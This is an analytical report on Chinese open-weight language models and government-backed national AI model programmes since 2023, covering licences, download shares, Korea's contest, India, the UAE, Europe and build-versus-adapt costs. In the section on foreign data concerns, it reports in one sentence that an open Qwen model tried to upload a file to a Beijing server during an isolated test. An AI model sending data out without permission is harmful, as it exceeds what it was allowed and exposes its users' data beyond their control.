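Open weights also let outsiders build on a company's work. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), for example, describes new "Chimera" models that researchers outside DeepSeek made by combining the parameters of its models. A company short of chips may benefit more from letting outsiders run its models. After launching Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot had so little computing power that it temporarily had to stop accepting new subscribers. Once the weights were out, cloud companies could serve the customers Moonshot lacked the capacity for. If this reasoning is right, American chip controls gave Chinese companies another reason to release their weights.

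Many foreign customers will not send their data to a service run from China. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot ten days after R1 came out, and Australia soon banned it from government devices. A business that runs the weights on its own servers doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data, which answers most of the objection but perhaps not all of it. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026).

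Another common explanation is that Chinese businesses pay little for software, so a developer loses few sales at home by giving its model away. The price war of 2024 fits this explanation, but the evidence is mostly indirect and mixed. ChinaTalk attributes the decision of some Chinese laboratories to start closing their models to a lack of funding. It reports that investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with some $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

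The Chinese government has encouraged open models, but its role seems to have been secondary. Its 2017 AI plan already promoted open source, and a more recent policy encourages universities to consider open-source contributions as well as publications when they evaluate researchers. Chinese diplomats present open models as a fairer alternative to American restrictions. But Meinhardt and colleagues note that the state has mostly created favourable conditions and has seldom subsidised open-weight developers directly. They think DeepSeek had little or no direct state support before its success. Official approval made openness politically safe for Chinese companies, but their business needs probably explain why they chose it.

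### How widely people use them

Researchers cannot count every use of a model that anyone may copy, so they rely on partial measures such as downloads. Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads on the site and American ones for 15.8%.

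*The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open language models, found much larger Chinese shares on other measures. China's share of newly adapted models, which developers make by further training existing ones, rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Europe's fell from 58% to 4%, mostly after January 2024. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese models' share of the tokens from open models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Total downloads of the models the report tracked reached 2.04 billion in March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier.

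Scientists have made a similar shift. Among research papers that used a single model family, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, and Qwen alone made up nearly half, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

These measures have different weaknesses. Automated systems can download the same model thousands of times, and OpenRouter attracts programmers who like to switch between models and care about price. Still, in the last two years of data, they all show that Chinese developers replaced Meta as the main suppliers of open models. The figures for adapted models and OpenRouter leave out closed models, so they do not show that China led in AI use as a whole.

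### More conditions in 2026

DeepSeek kept to the most generous licensing terms, releasing V4 in two sizes under the MIT licence on 24 April 2026. V4 keeps V3's small routed experts and its method of dividing work among them, according to the technical paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek's researchers estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models.

ChinaTalk, citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reports that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting its software to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips after all, lost important researchers to rivals, and started looking for outside investors in April. It also warned customers that capacity for the larger V4 would be limited until Huawei delivered more new Ascend 950 systems.

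Moonshot's licence terms became stricter as its models improved. Under Kimi K2's 2025 licence, only very large commercial users had to display the model's name. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group has taken in more than $20 million over 12 months. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compared the two licences and found seven providers already offering K3 on OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's price.

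The new condition affects almost every cloud company. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so few customers could run the model themselves. Most have to use a provider that pays Moonshot or may have to pay it. A university or business can still use K3 internally for free. Interconnected points out that the contracts also create a legal risk, because it would be easier for the US government to ban American companies from doing business with Moonshot than to ban downloads.

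Moonshot also sold access to K3 for 11 days before it published the weights. For the improved K3.1 Pro, the gap was 12 days, from 23 October to 4 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company said it had first removed hacking material from the training data.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence in July 2025. In 2026 it released GLM-5.1, an open model with 754 billion parameters, and by October it had reached GLM-5.3.

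Alibaba, by contrast, offered Qwen4-Max only through its own services in November and promised to open the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models later, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. The company had usually kept its largest "Max" models closed. The exception was Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, the first Max model with open weights, as a Korean developers' forum noted in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Some coverage nonetheless treated the closed release of Qwen4-Max as a break with Alibaba's past.

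| Model | Date | Parameters (active per token) | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | open, with limits on use |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | open, MIT licence |
| Qwen3, largest version | April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | open, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | open; very large users must show its name |
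| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion) | open, MIT licence |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | open, MIT licence |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (about 104 billion) | open; larger resellers need an agreement |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | open |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion (about 104 billion) | open from November |
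| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion (71 billion) | closed |

The active figure for Kimi K3 is that of K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training K3 further.

### The American response

Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that America needed leading open models "founded on American values", because such models could become global standards and therefore had geostrategic value. It left developers to decide whether to release their models. The government would help start-ups and academics get computing power and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. The plan also told the Commerce Department to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions.

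OpenAI released two gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion on each token. Four months later, 22 Chinese models ranked above it on Chatbot Arena, though that ranking probably understated its ability. Only three of the Chinese models in the same comparison scored higher on an index of ten tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Even so, gpt-oss appeared in just 0.7% of the papers examined in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, though it had been out for less time than most of its rivals.

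Google and Nvidia also released open models. By December 2026 the strongest American open model was Amazon's Ergo, which the researcher Sebastian Raschka still ranked behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Google, like OpenAI, kept its best models closed. American companies could earn far more by selling access to such models than by giving them away, so the Action Plan's encouragement did little to change their reasons for keeping them closed.

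### Will Chinese models stay open?

Sceptics see openness as a strategy for companies that are behind. They argue that a company that cannot charge much for its model gives it away to win users, and will stop once it has something worth selling. OpenAI published less as its models became more valuable. Qwen4-Max fits the pattern, and in April 2026 ChinaTalk was already describing a move away from openness among Chinese laboratories.

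A company's rank doesn't explain very well whether it releases a model's weights. The best example is Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. At launch, Artificial Analysis scored it above every other model except Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), yet Moonshot released the weights. Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max's weights, although the model came first on only four of the 16 tests that Alibaba published.

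Computing power explains it better. Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider and can sell a closed model to its existing customers. Moonshot needs other companies' machines to reach the market, and its new licence is an attempt to get paid when those companies sell access to its models. DeepSeek fits this explanation less well, because it has neither a large cloud business nor much revenue, yet still gives its models away on the least restrictive terms. How long it can do so may depend on what its new investors want.

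Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, predicted in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that Chinese open-weight laboratories would have trouble raising money, perhaps as early as late 2026, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later. Lambert also expected the United States to start slowly regaining users of open models in early 2027.

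China has dozens of developers, and some do not depend on selling models. Xiaomi makes phones and Meituan delivers food, and either could treat a free model as advertising or as a way to hurt a competitor. With so many companies competing, at least one will probably find it worthwhile to release a strong model, which puts pressure on the others, as DeepSeek did on Baidu. Strong Chinese open models are therefore likely to keep appearing for some years, though it is much less certain that any particular company will keep releasing its best model.

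## National model programmes since 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies led most large-model projects outside the United States and China. Governments contributed little beyond computer time, as France did for BLOOM. By mid-2026, 67 countries had at least one government-backed project to build AI data centres, models or datasets, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's list of such projects outside the United States and China grew from one in January 2023 to 184 in June 2026. The list omits projects that began before December 2022, so it understates how many existed at the start.

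### From company projects to policy

ChatGPT made language models familiar to ministers and voters, and the first programmes followed within about a year. In December 2023, Singapore committed S$70 million (about US$52 million) to develop a language model for Southeast Asia. Japan's industry ministry began paying for developers' computing in February 2024, and India's cabinet approved a national AI mission in March.

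DeepSeek's R1 then suggested that a developer without the best chips or the budget of an American lab could come close to the frontier. On 30 January 2025, ten days after R1's release, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, invited companies to propose an Indian foundation model. Three weeks later South Korea's government announced a plan for a "World Best LLM", the forerunner of its present contest.

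OpenEuroLLM, the European Union's main public model project, started work on 1 February 2025, but its members had won their funding before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 did not prompt the project. CNAS counted 51 new projects in the second half of 2025, the most in any half-year. R1 may have prompted some of them, but the United States also imposed tariffs on allies in 2025, which gave those countries another reason to depend less on American suppliers.

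In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. South Korean officials have since cited Mythos as a reason for a second, much larger programme.

The table compares the main efforts and includes Mistral, a private company, for contrast. Training compute is estimated at six floating-point operations per active parameter per training token.

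| Programme | Sponsor | Money | Model (active parameters) | Training compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's contest | science ministry | about $350 million | A.X K2, 688 billion (33 billion) | under 2.0 × 10²⁴ | three teams left; last two due in February 2027 |
| IndiaAI Mission | central government | about $1.25 billion, only part of it for models | Sarvam 105B, 105 billion (10.3 billion) | 7.4 × 10²³ | open weights, March 2026 |
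| Falcon, UAE | Abu Dhabi government | not published | Falcon 180B, 180 billion (all) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | led a ranking of open models in 2023 |
| OpenEuroLLM | European Commission and members | €37.4 million | 2.15 billion (all) | 1.3 × 10²¹ each | 38 single-language test models |
| Apertus, Switzerland | federal universities | no separate total | 70 billion (all) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | open weights and data recipe, September 2025 |
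| Mistral, France | private investors | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 | Mistral Large 3, 675 billion (41 billion) | not published | open weights, December 2025 |

### South Korea's tournament

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest in June 2025 to build a domestic model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. Fifteen groups applied, and in August the ministry picked five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the AI arm of the games company NC, and the start-up Upstage. The ministry praised them for seeking to build models from scratch and for letting other companies use the results commercially, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025).

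About every six months, judges would remove the weakest team and the ministry would give that team's resources to the others. Asia Business Daily put the initial budget at about 200 billion won ($145 million). *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) estimated the total at about $350 million. The paper reports that, for the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100s from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. The government also spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news and broadcasts from Korean companies.

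The first evaluation, in January 2026, gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert review and 25 for user tests. LG scored highest, with 90.2 against an average of 79.7, as The Korea Times reported in *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). NC AI came last and was eliminated. The ministry then disqualified Naver because part of its model came from China, although its scores were high enough to advance.

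#### What counts as built from scratch

Naver had taken a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder is a separate network that turns pictures into numbers a language model can work with. Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* describes an analysis that found 99.5% cosine similarity between the parameters of Naver's encoder and Qwen's, meaning that they were almost the same apart from scale.

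Under the ministry's definition, a team could use open-source tools, but it had to train every parameter from scratch on data it had obtained itself, and no outside licence could limit Korean control of the result. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and could switch to it. According to Asia Business Daily, the ministry refused to consider this because the explanation arrived after the evaluation had begun. The July 2025 guidelines had required domestic design and pre-training but had not expressly required every component to be trained from scratch. Kan and colleagues say the ministry decided whether auxiliary components had to meet this requirement only after the teams had submitted their models.

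Upstage faced a different accusation, that it had copied GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu. Upstage's chief executive held a public session on 2 January and showed training logs and intermediate versions of its model, KoreaTechDesk reported, and the company stayed in the programme. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 519-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, but its design has two distinctive features of DeepSeek-V3: many small experts with one shared expert, and a compressed store of keys and values. The ministry's rule permitted this because it applied to the model's parameters, not its design.

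Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued in Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* that the ministry was testing the wrong thing, because the legal right to modify and run a model mattered more than its origin. The argument is persuasive for the model Naver submitted, since Alibaba had released the encoder under the Apache 2.0 licence, which it cannot revoke for people who comply with the terms. The ministry's rule makes more sense as a test of skill, because a team that has trained every part itself could do so again if Chinese companies stopped releasing their models.

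#### The best score goes out

Naver declined to return, so the ministry recruited Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people. All four teams had new models by the summer. SK Telecom's stated aim was to reduce "reliance on foreign proprietary systems" with a model that understands Korean language and culture (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). Upstage built a smaller model, with 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, and trained it on 10 trillion tokens using about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), it roughly matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro at producing Korean office documents and is less than a sixth of the size.

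Motif 3 did best on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but the judges eliminated it in August. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that it scored 47 and ranked tenth in the world, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China.

That could happen partly because the Intelligence Index counted for only 25 of the contest's 100 points, so Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage on the index was worth only 2.5 points. In the user tests, five points separated first from last. Kan and colleagues report that Motif came last in both the user tests and the expert review, and they object that testers knew whose model they were using, which could have favoured famous companies. Some people suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the benchmark. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation (안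 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*).

The ministry at first withheld the leaders' scores in each category. It released them two days later after complaints about secrecy in a publicly funded project, but still gave no overall ranking, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). Officials said they wanted models that industry and government would use, and that Motif had scored lower for usability. That aim is reasonable, but it differs from the 95% target. The world's best models scored 61 to 63 that month, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). Motif had reached about 75% of the top score, and the four Korean teams averaged roughly 38, or 60% of it.

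#### A second programme

By September the ministry was reviewing the whole design. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reported that the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised to finish the contest but said Korea must also pursue frontier AI. Officials attributed the review to faster-than-expected advances in American and Chinese models. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that those models were already advancing when the project began and that Korea had lacked a strategy.

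The new frontier project has a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), ten times the estimated cost of the contest. The government will take a stake in the company or companies it selects, and private investors must match the public money. Of the total, 800 billion won is for training data and 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The GPU money comes to about $290,000 a chip, so it presumably also covers servers, networking and running costs.

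Korea's programme now has far more money, but its stated goal has become more modest. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said it was unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, but that Korea could aim for something close to the top Chinese open models (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), American private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025. That is about 80 times the Korean sum.

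The ministry planned to invite bids once parliament had passed the 2027 budget and to choose the recipients around February (이 (2026), *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). The contest's last two teams may join the new project or adapt their models to particular industries. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who doubted that the programmes would stay distinct, because Korean users would probably prefer the stronger model. In November President Lee Jae-myung asked parliament for 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) for AI and related projects, including semiconductors, nearly twice the 2026 figure (AsiaOne (2026), *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment in record budget*).

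### India: cheap computing, then models

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years, and the biggest share, ₹45.6 billion, goes to computing. Private data centres supply the GPUs. The government pays part of the rent, which brings the average price for Indian companies and researchers down to about ₹65 ($0.75) an hour. The government planned for 10,000 GPUs and had arranged for more than 38,000 by late 2025.

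In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2023, as the first company to build an Indian foundation model. It promised Sarvam 4,096 H100s for six months, with a subsidy of about ₹990 million ($12 million). Sarvam presented two models at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 and published their weights the following month. Both are mixtures of experts trained from scratch. The 30-billion-parameter model uses 2.4 billion on each token and learned from 16 trillion tokens. The 105-billion-parameter model uses 10.3 billion and learned from 12 trillion, so its training took

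6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP

This is more than twice GPT-3's compute but less than a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's. If Sarvam's engineers had matched DeepSeek's efficiency, the two runs together would have taken only about eight days on 4,096 chips. Sarvam must therefore either have used most of the promised computing time for experiments, data preparation and later training, or not have needed it. In Sarvam's own tests, the larger model scored close to gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model of similar size.

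Sarvam designed the models for India's 22 official languages, including text that mixes them with English or is written in Latin letters. It runs the smaller model in telephone and chat agents for businesses and the larger one in its own assistant, Indus. The government has since backed other developers, including BharatGen, a university group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. BharatGen received about ₹9.9 billion, ten times Sarvam's subsidy, and showed a 17-billion-parameter model, Param2, at the same summit. CNAS counted 11 government-backed AI projects in India by mid-2026, more than in any other country on its list.

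### The United Arab Emirates: from Falcon to data centres

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by Abu Dhabi's government, released Falcon 40B in May 2023. The institute initially asked commercial users for royalties but dropped the demand within days. In September it released Falcon 180B, a dense model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 A100s. The training run took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 a year later. Falcon 180B led Hugging Face's ranking of open pre-trained models. The institute trained it on Amazon's cloud, so Abu Dhabi relied on an American company for computing hardware despite having ample money.

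The institute then turned to smaller models that cost less to run. The largest in its Falcon-H1 family, released in May 2025, had 34 billion parameters. Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, and the state-linked company G42 also developed models, starting in 2023 with Jais, which works in Arabic and English. They based K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, on Qwen. In January 2026 the university released a second version based on its own 70-billion-parameter model.

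By May 2025, the United Arab Emirates was focusing its AI strategy mainly on computing capacity. During President Trump's visit that month, the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of electrical capacity. G42 would build it, and American companies would operate data centres there and sell cloud services to the region. OpenAI and its partners took one gigawatt for a cluster named Stargate UAE, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

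Five gigawatts is far more than the country needs to train its own models at close to their present scale. According to Kan and colleagues, Motif trained the best Korean model on 768 chips that together draw less than two megawatts. The campus makes more sense as an export business that trades energy, land and capital for American chips and a place in the American supply chain. Having the computers on Emirati soil gives the government some influence, but less control than owning a model would, because Washington licenses the chips and American firms will run much of the capacity.

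### Europe: one company and two kinds of public project

Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023 by former DeepMind and Meta researchers, is the European developer closest to the frontier. It raised €105 million within weeks of starting, and €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. It trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs and released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. The French state holds a small stake through its investment bank, and President Macron told television viewers in February 2025 to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT, but investors and customers still set most of the company's priorities.

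OpenEuroLLM has 20 members, including universities, supercomputing centres and companies, and a budget of €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the European Union. Mistral's 2025 funding round was about 45 times the consortium's total budget. The consortium also gets time on Europe's public supercomputers. Its task is to build a family of open models covering all 24 official EU languages and several others. In 2025, it and a related EU project published 38 small models, each for a different language. These let researchers compare training data across languages, but they are far too weak to compete with commercial products.

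Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained the Apertus models with the national supercomputing centre on up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips. The larger model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. The team published the weights, the code and the method for rebuilding the dataset. It also removed material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even where older copies of the pages were available.

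Apertus used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3, but was a weaker model. This is partly because it uses all its parameters on every token and its team put much less work into reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming. Its restrictions on data probably weakened it too. A public institution can therefore obtain the computing power for a large training run without getting a frontier model. The canton of Ticino has still been able to adapt Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

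Germany is now trying a contest too. Its innovation agency announced in July 2026 that ten teams from five countries would enter a €125 million challenge to build laboratories able to compete with those of the US and China (SPRIND (2026)). Each team can win up to €26.5 million, but the budget could pay that much to at most four, so the agency must expect most to get less or drop out.

### Japan, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Latin America

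Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) spreads its support across many developers through GENIAC, which provides computing to those it selects. The programme's fourth cycle had 16 projects, according to METI. In the first cycle, the Tokyo company Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model, on 2 trillion tokens. In December 2025 the Japanese press reported a more concentrated plan, worth about ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) over five years, for a new company to build a trillion-parameter model with help from SoftBank and Preferred Networks.

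Singapore spent S$70 million on SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Its developers trained the first versions, which had up to 7 billion parameters, from scratch, and later adapted models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority built the Arabic model ALLaM. Humain, an AI company that the country's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, took over the model and based a chatbot on a 34-billion-parameter version. Like the Emirates, Humain is spending mainly on data centres that use American chips.

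Sanctions have pushed Russia to develop its own models. Sber launched its GigaChat assistant in April 2023, and in November 2025 it released the weights of a mixture-of-experts model with 702 billion parameters. That month President Putin said Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign systems.

Latin American programmes have had the least money. Latam-GPT, led by Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence with partners across the region, adapted Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with local text and launched in February 2026. Its initial budget was about $550,000. Brazil has a national AI plan of R$23 billion (about $4 billion) for 2024 to 2028, but the money for models also has to cover computers, training and public services.

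### Where the disclosed money is

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the broadest attempt to compare such programmes. To be included, a project must have a documented government commitment and a material contribution, such as money, land or computer time. It must also treat domestic AI as a national asset for security, the economy or culture, and produce computing capacity, a model or a dataset. If the budget is published, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data. If it isn't, researchers judge whether the project is large enough. They exclude endorsements without resources and ordinary purchases of access to commercial models.

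Investment is much more concentrated among countries than projects are. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top group, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. CNAS lists only one project for 40% of the countries it covers.

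These totals are a weak guide to what governments have spent. CNAS adds together announced roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because its sources often do not separate them. One entry lists $3.54 billion for a government cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, or up to $880,000 a chip. That equals the 13 billion dirhams Abu Dhabi budgeted for its whole government digital strategy, so most of it is probably for other things. A few errors of that size could change the ranking, though the broad finding that a handful of large investments dominate would probably hold.

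The number of projects also depends on how projects are counted. Each European country that hosts part of a shared EU computing programme gets a separate entry, which raises Europe's total without any extra spending.

### Why governments pay

Programmes with small budgets are motivated mainly by language and culture. Latam-GPT, SEA-LION and OpenEuroLLM exist largely because commercial developers serve some languages badly, and improving on that doesn't require a frontier model. India also has a strong interest in supporting its languages and culture, and it wants to build an AI industry.

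Fear of losing access to foreign AI is the main motive in Russia, which has already lost much of its access, and the fear has grown in South Korea. Kan and colleagues note that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was similarly delayed. Ryu, the Korean vice minister, has said that leading countries increasingly treat AI models as security assets. Models trained from scratch made up about 40% of model projects by mid-2026, a record share, and CNAS attributes the rise to the same fear.

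Japan's motives are mostly industrial. The ministry that runs GENIAC wants domestic companies to be able to develop and use generative AI, and Chatham House likewise describes Japan's approach as centred on economic advantage and productivity. Industrial policy also explains much of the Emirati and Saudi spending on data centres, since both governments want income that does not depend on oil.

Officials rarely admit to seeking prestige, but it was probably one motive for Falcon 180B, which was too large for most users to run and greatly improved Abu Dhabi's reputation. Ryu was more open, presenting the August results as confirmation that Korea was one of the world's three leading AI powers.

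Nvidia has promoted the idea of sovereign AI harder than any other company. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit of governments in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needed to own the production of its intelligence. Kan and colleagues explain that Nvidia needs other buyers because Anthropic and OpenAI are taking a growing share of new computing capacity and most of its largest customers are designing chips to replace its own. Nvidia supplies GPUs to 45% of the infrastructure projects on CNAS's list. Washington also has an interest in selling AI abroad. In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened a programme to help American companies export complete packages of AI technology, as CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes.

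Many governments already had their own reasons to act before Nvidia's campaign, so it probably affected what they bought more than whether they acted. In the first half of 2026, 80% of new projects on the list involved infrastructure and only 5% involved data, although text in the national language is the input a foreign supplier is least able to provide.

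## What national programmes gain by building, adapting or buying models

A government that wants a language model can train one from scratch, further train another developer's open-weight model, or pay for access to a model that someone else controls. Singapore has done all three. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer governments a framework for choosing among these routes, covering sovereignty, security, cost, skills and language. Some of them led work on SEA-LION and Apertus, the Singaporean and Swiss public models, so they know the practical problems well but may be inclined to see value in such projects.

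### The work and the cost

A team that trains from scratch has to collect and clean trillions of tokens, design the network, and keep thousands of chips running together for weeks. Then it must teach the model to follow instructions and test the result. Hardware failures are routine. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

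Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours, according to Lu and colleagues' figures, which would cost about $12 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. They also cite an estimate that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run. Salaries are an additional cost. In return, the government chooses the model's training data and has a team that could do the work again.

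Adapting open weights takes far less computing than building a model because another developer has already done the first stage of training. Singapore's developers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on another 200 billion tokens, many of them in Southeast Asian languages. This took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly one-eightieth of the total used to train the Apertus model of the same size. Meta had already used more than 6 million chip-hours to train its own Llama 3 model of that size.

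More ambitious adaptation costs more. The information company Thomson Reuters reworked a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in three months, with at most three dozen technical staff and 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to its *Thomson technical report*. That is at most about 800,000 chip-hours. The company's head of AI research, Jonathan Richard Schwarz, argued in Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach* that this offers countries an alternative to spending a billion dollars on training from scratch.

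A government that buys access gets the strongest model it is allowed to use almost immediately. It can pay by the token through an API, or pay more for a private copy in an approved data centre. It can also keep its documents in its own database and give the model only the passages relevant to each question, a method called retrieval. The contracts that Lu and colleagues cite range from about A$50,000 in Australia to $200 million at the US Department of Defense. But the supplier can raise its prices, and leading companies often replace or retire a model within a year.

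| Route | Rough cost | What the government controls | What others can still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | about $12 million in chip time for Apertus; over $1 billion for a frontier run by 2027 | training data, design, finished model | new chips, and often cloud services or capital |
| Adapt open weights | from a few hundred dollars in chip time to several million dollars | its own copy and any changes to it | the next base model, new chips |
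| Buy access | depends on use | its own documents and how staff use the model | the model itself, its price and its version |

The frontier estimate and the upper figure for adaptation come from *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), which examines how far countries without a frontier laboratory can protect themselves. The paper estimates that domestic machines for running models on sensitive government work cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A country that adapts a model cheaply may therefore spend much more on the computers to run it.

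### Jupiter-N: a British model on an American base

Locai Labs, a London start-up, has adapted both a Chinese and an American model for British use. In November 2025 it launched L1-Large, an adapted version of Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Tech.eu's *Locai Labs launches the UK’s first foundational LLM* (2025) reported that the model beat GPT-5 and Claude on Arena Hard v2, a test of how well a model's answers match human preferences. The model card, Locai Labs' *Locai L1-Large*, lists a score of 72.9, against 68.9 for GPT-5 with reasoning turned off. Unmodified Qwen3 scored 70.8, so Locai's changes account for about half of the lead over GPT-5. On tests of instruction-following, mathematics and science, L1-Large scored within one point of Qwen3. Locai said the model's Welsh had improved but gave no Welsh score.

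For its next model, Jupiter-N, Locai switched to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) explains that Nvidia had published the training data as well as the weights, so outsiders could audit the model.

Locai used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For each grid of parameters W that it adapts, the new model uses

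W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

where A and B are two much thinner grids, r is their width and α sets the strength of the change. Jupiter-N used r = 16 and α = 32. If W had 4,096 rows and columns, it would hold 16.8 million numbers, and A and B together only 131,072, or less than 1% as many.

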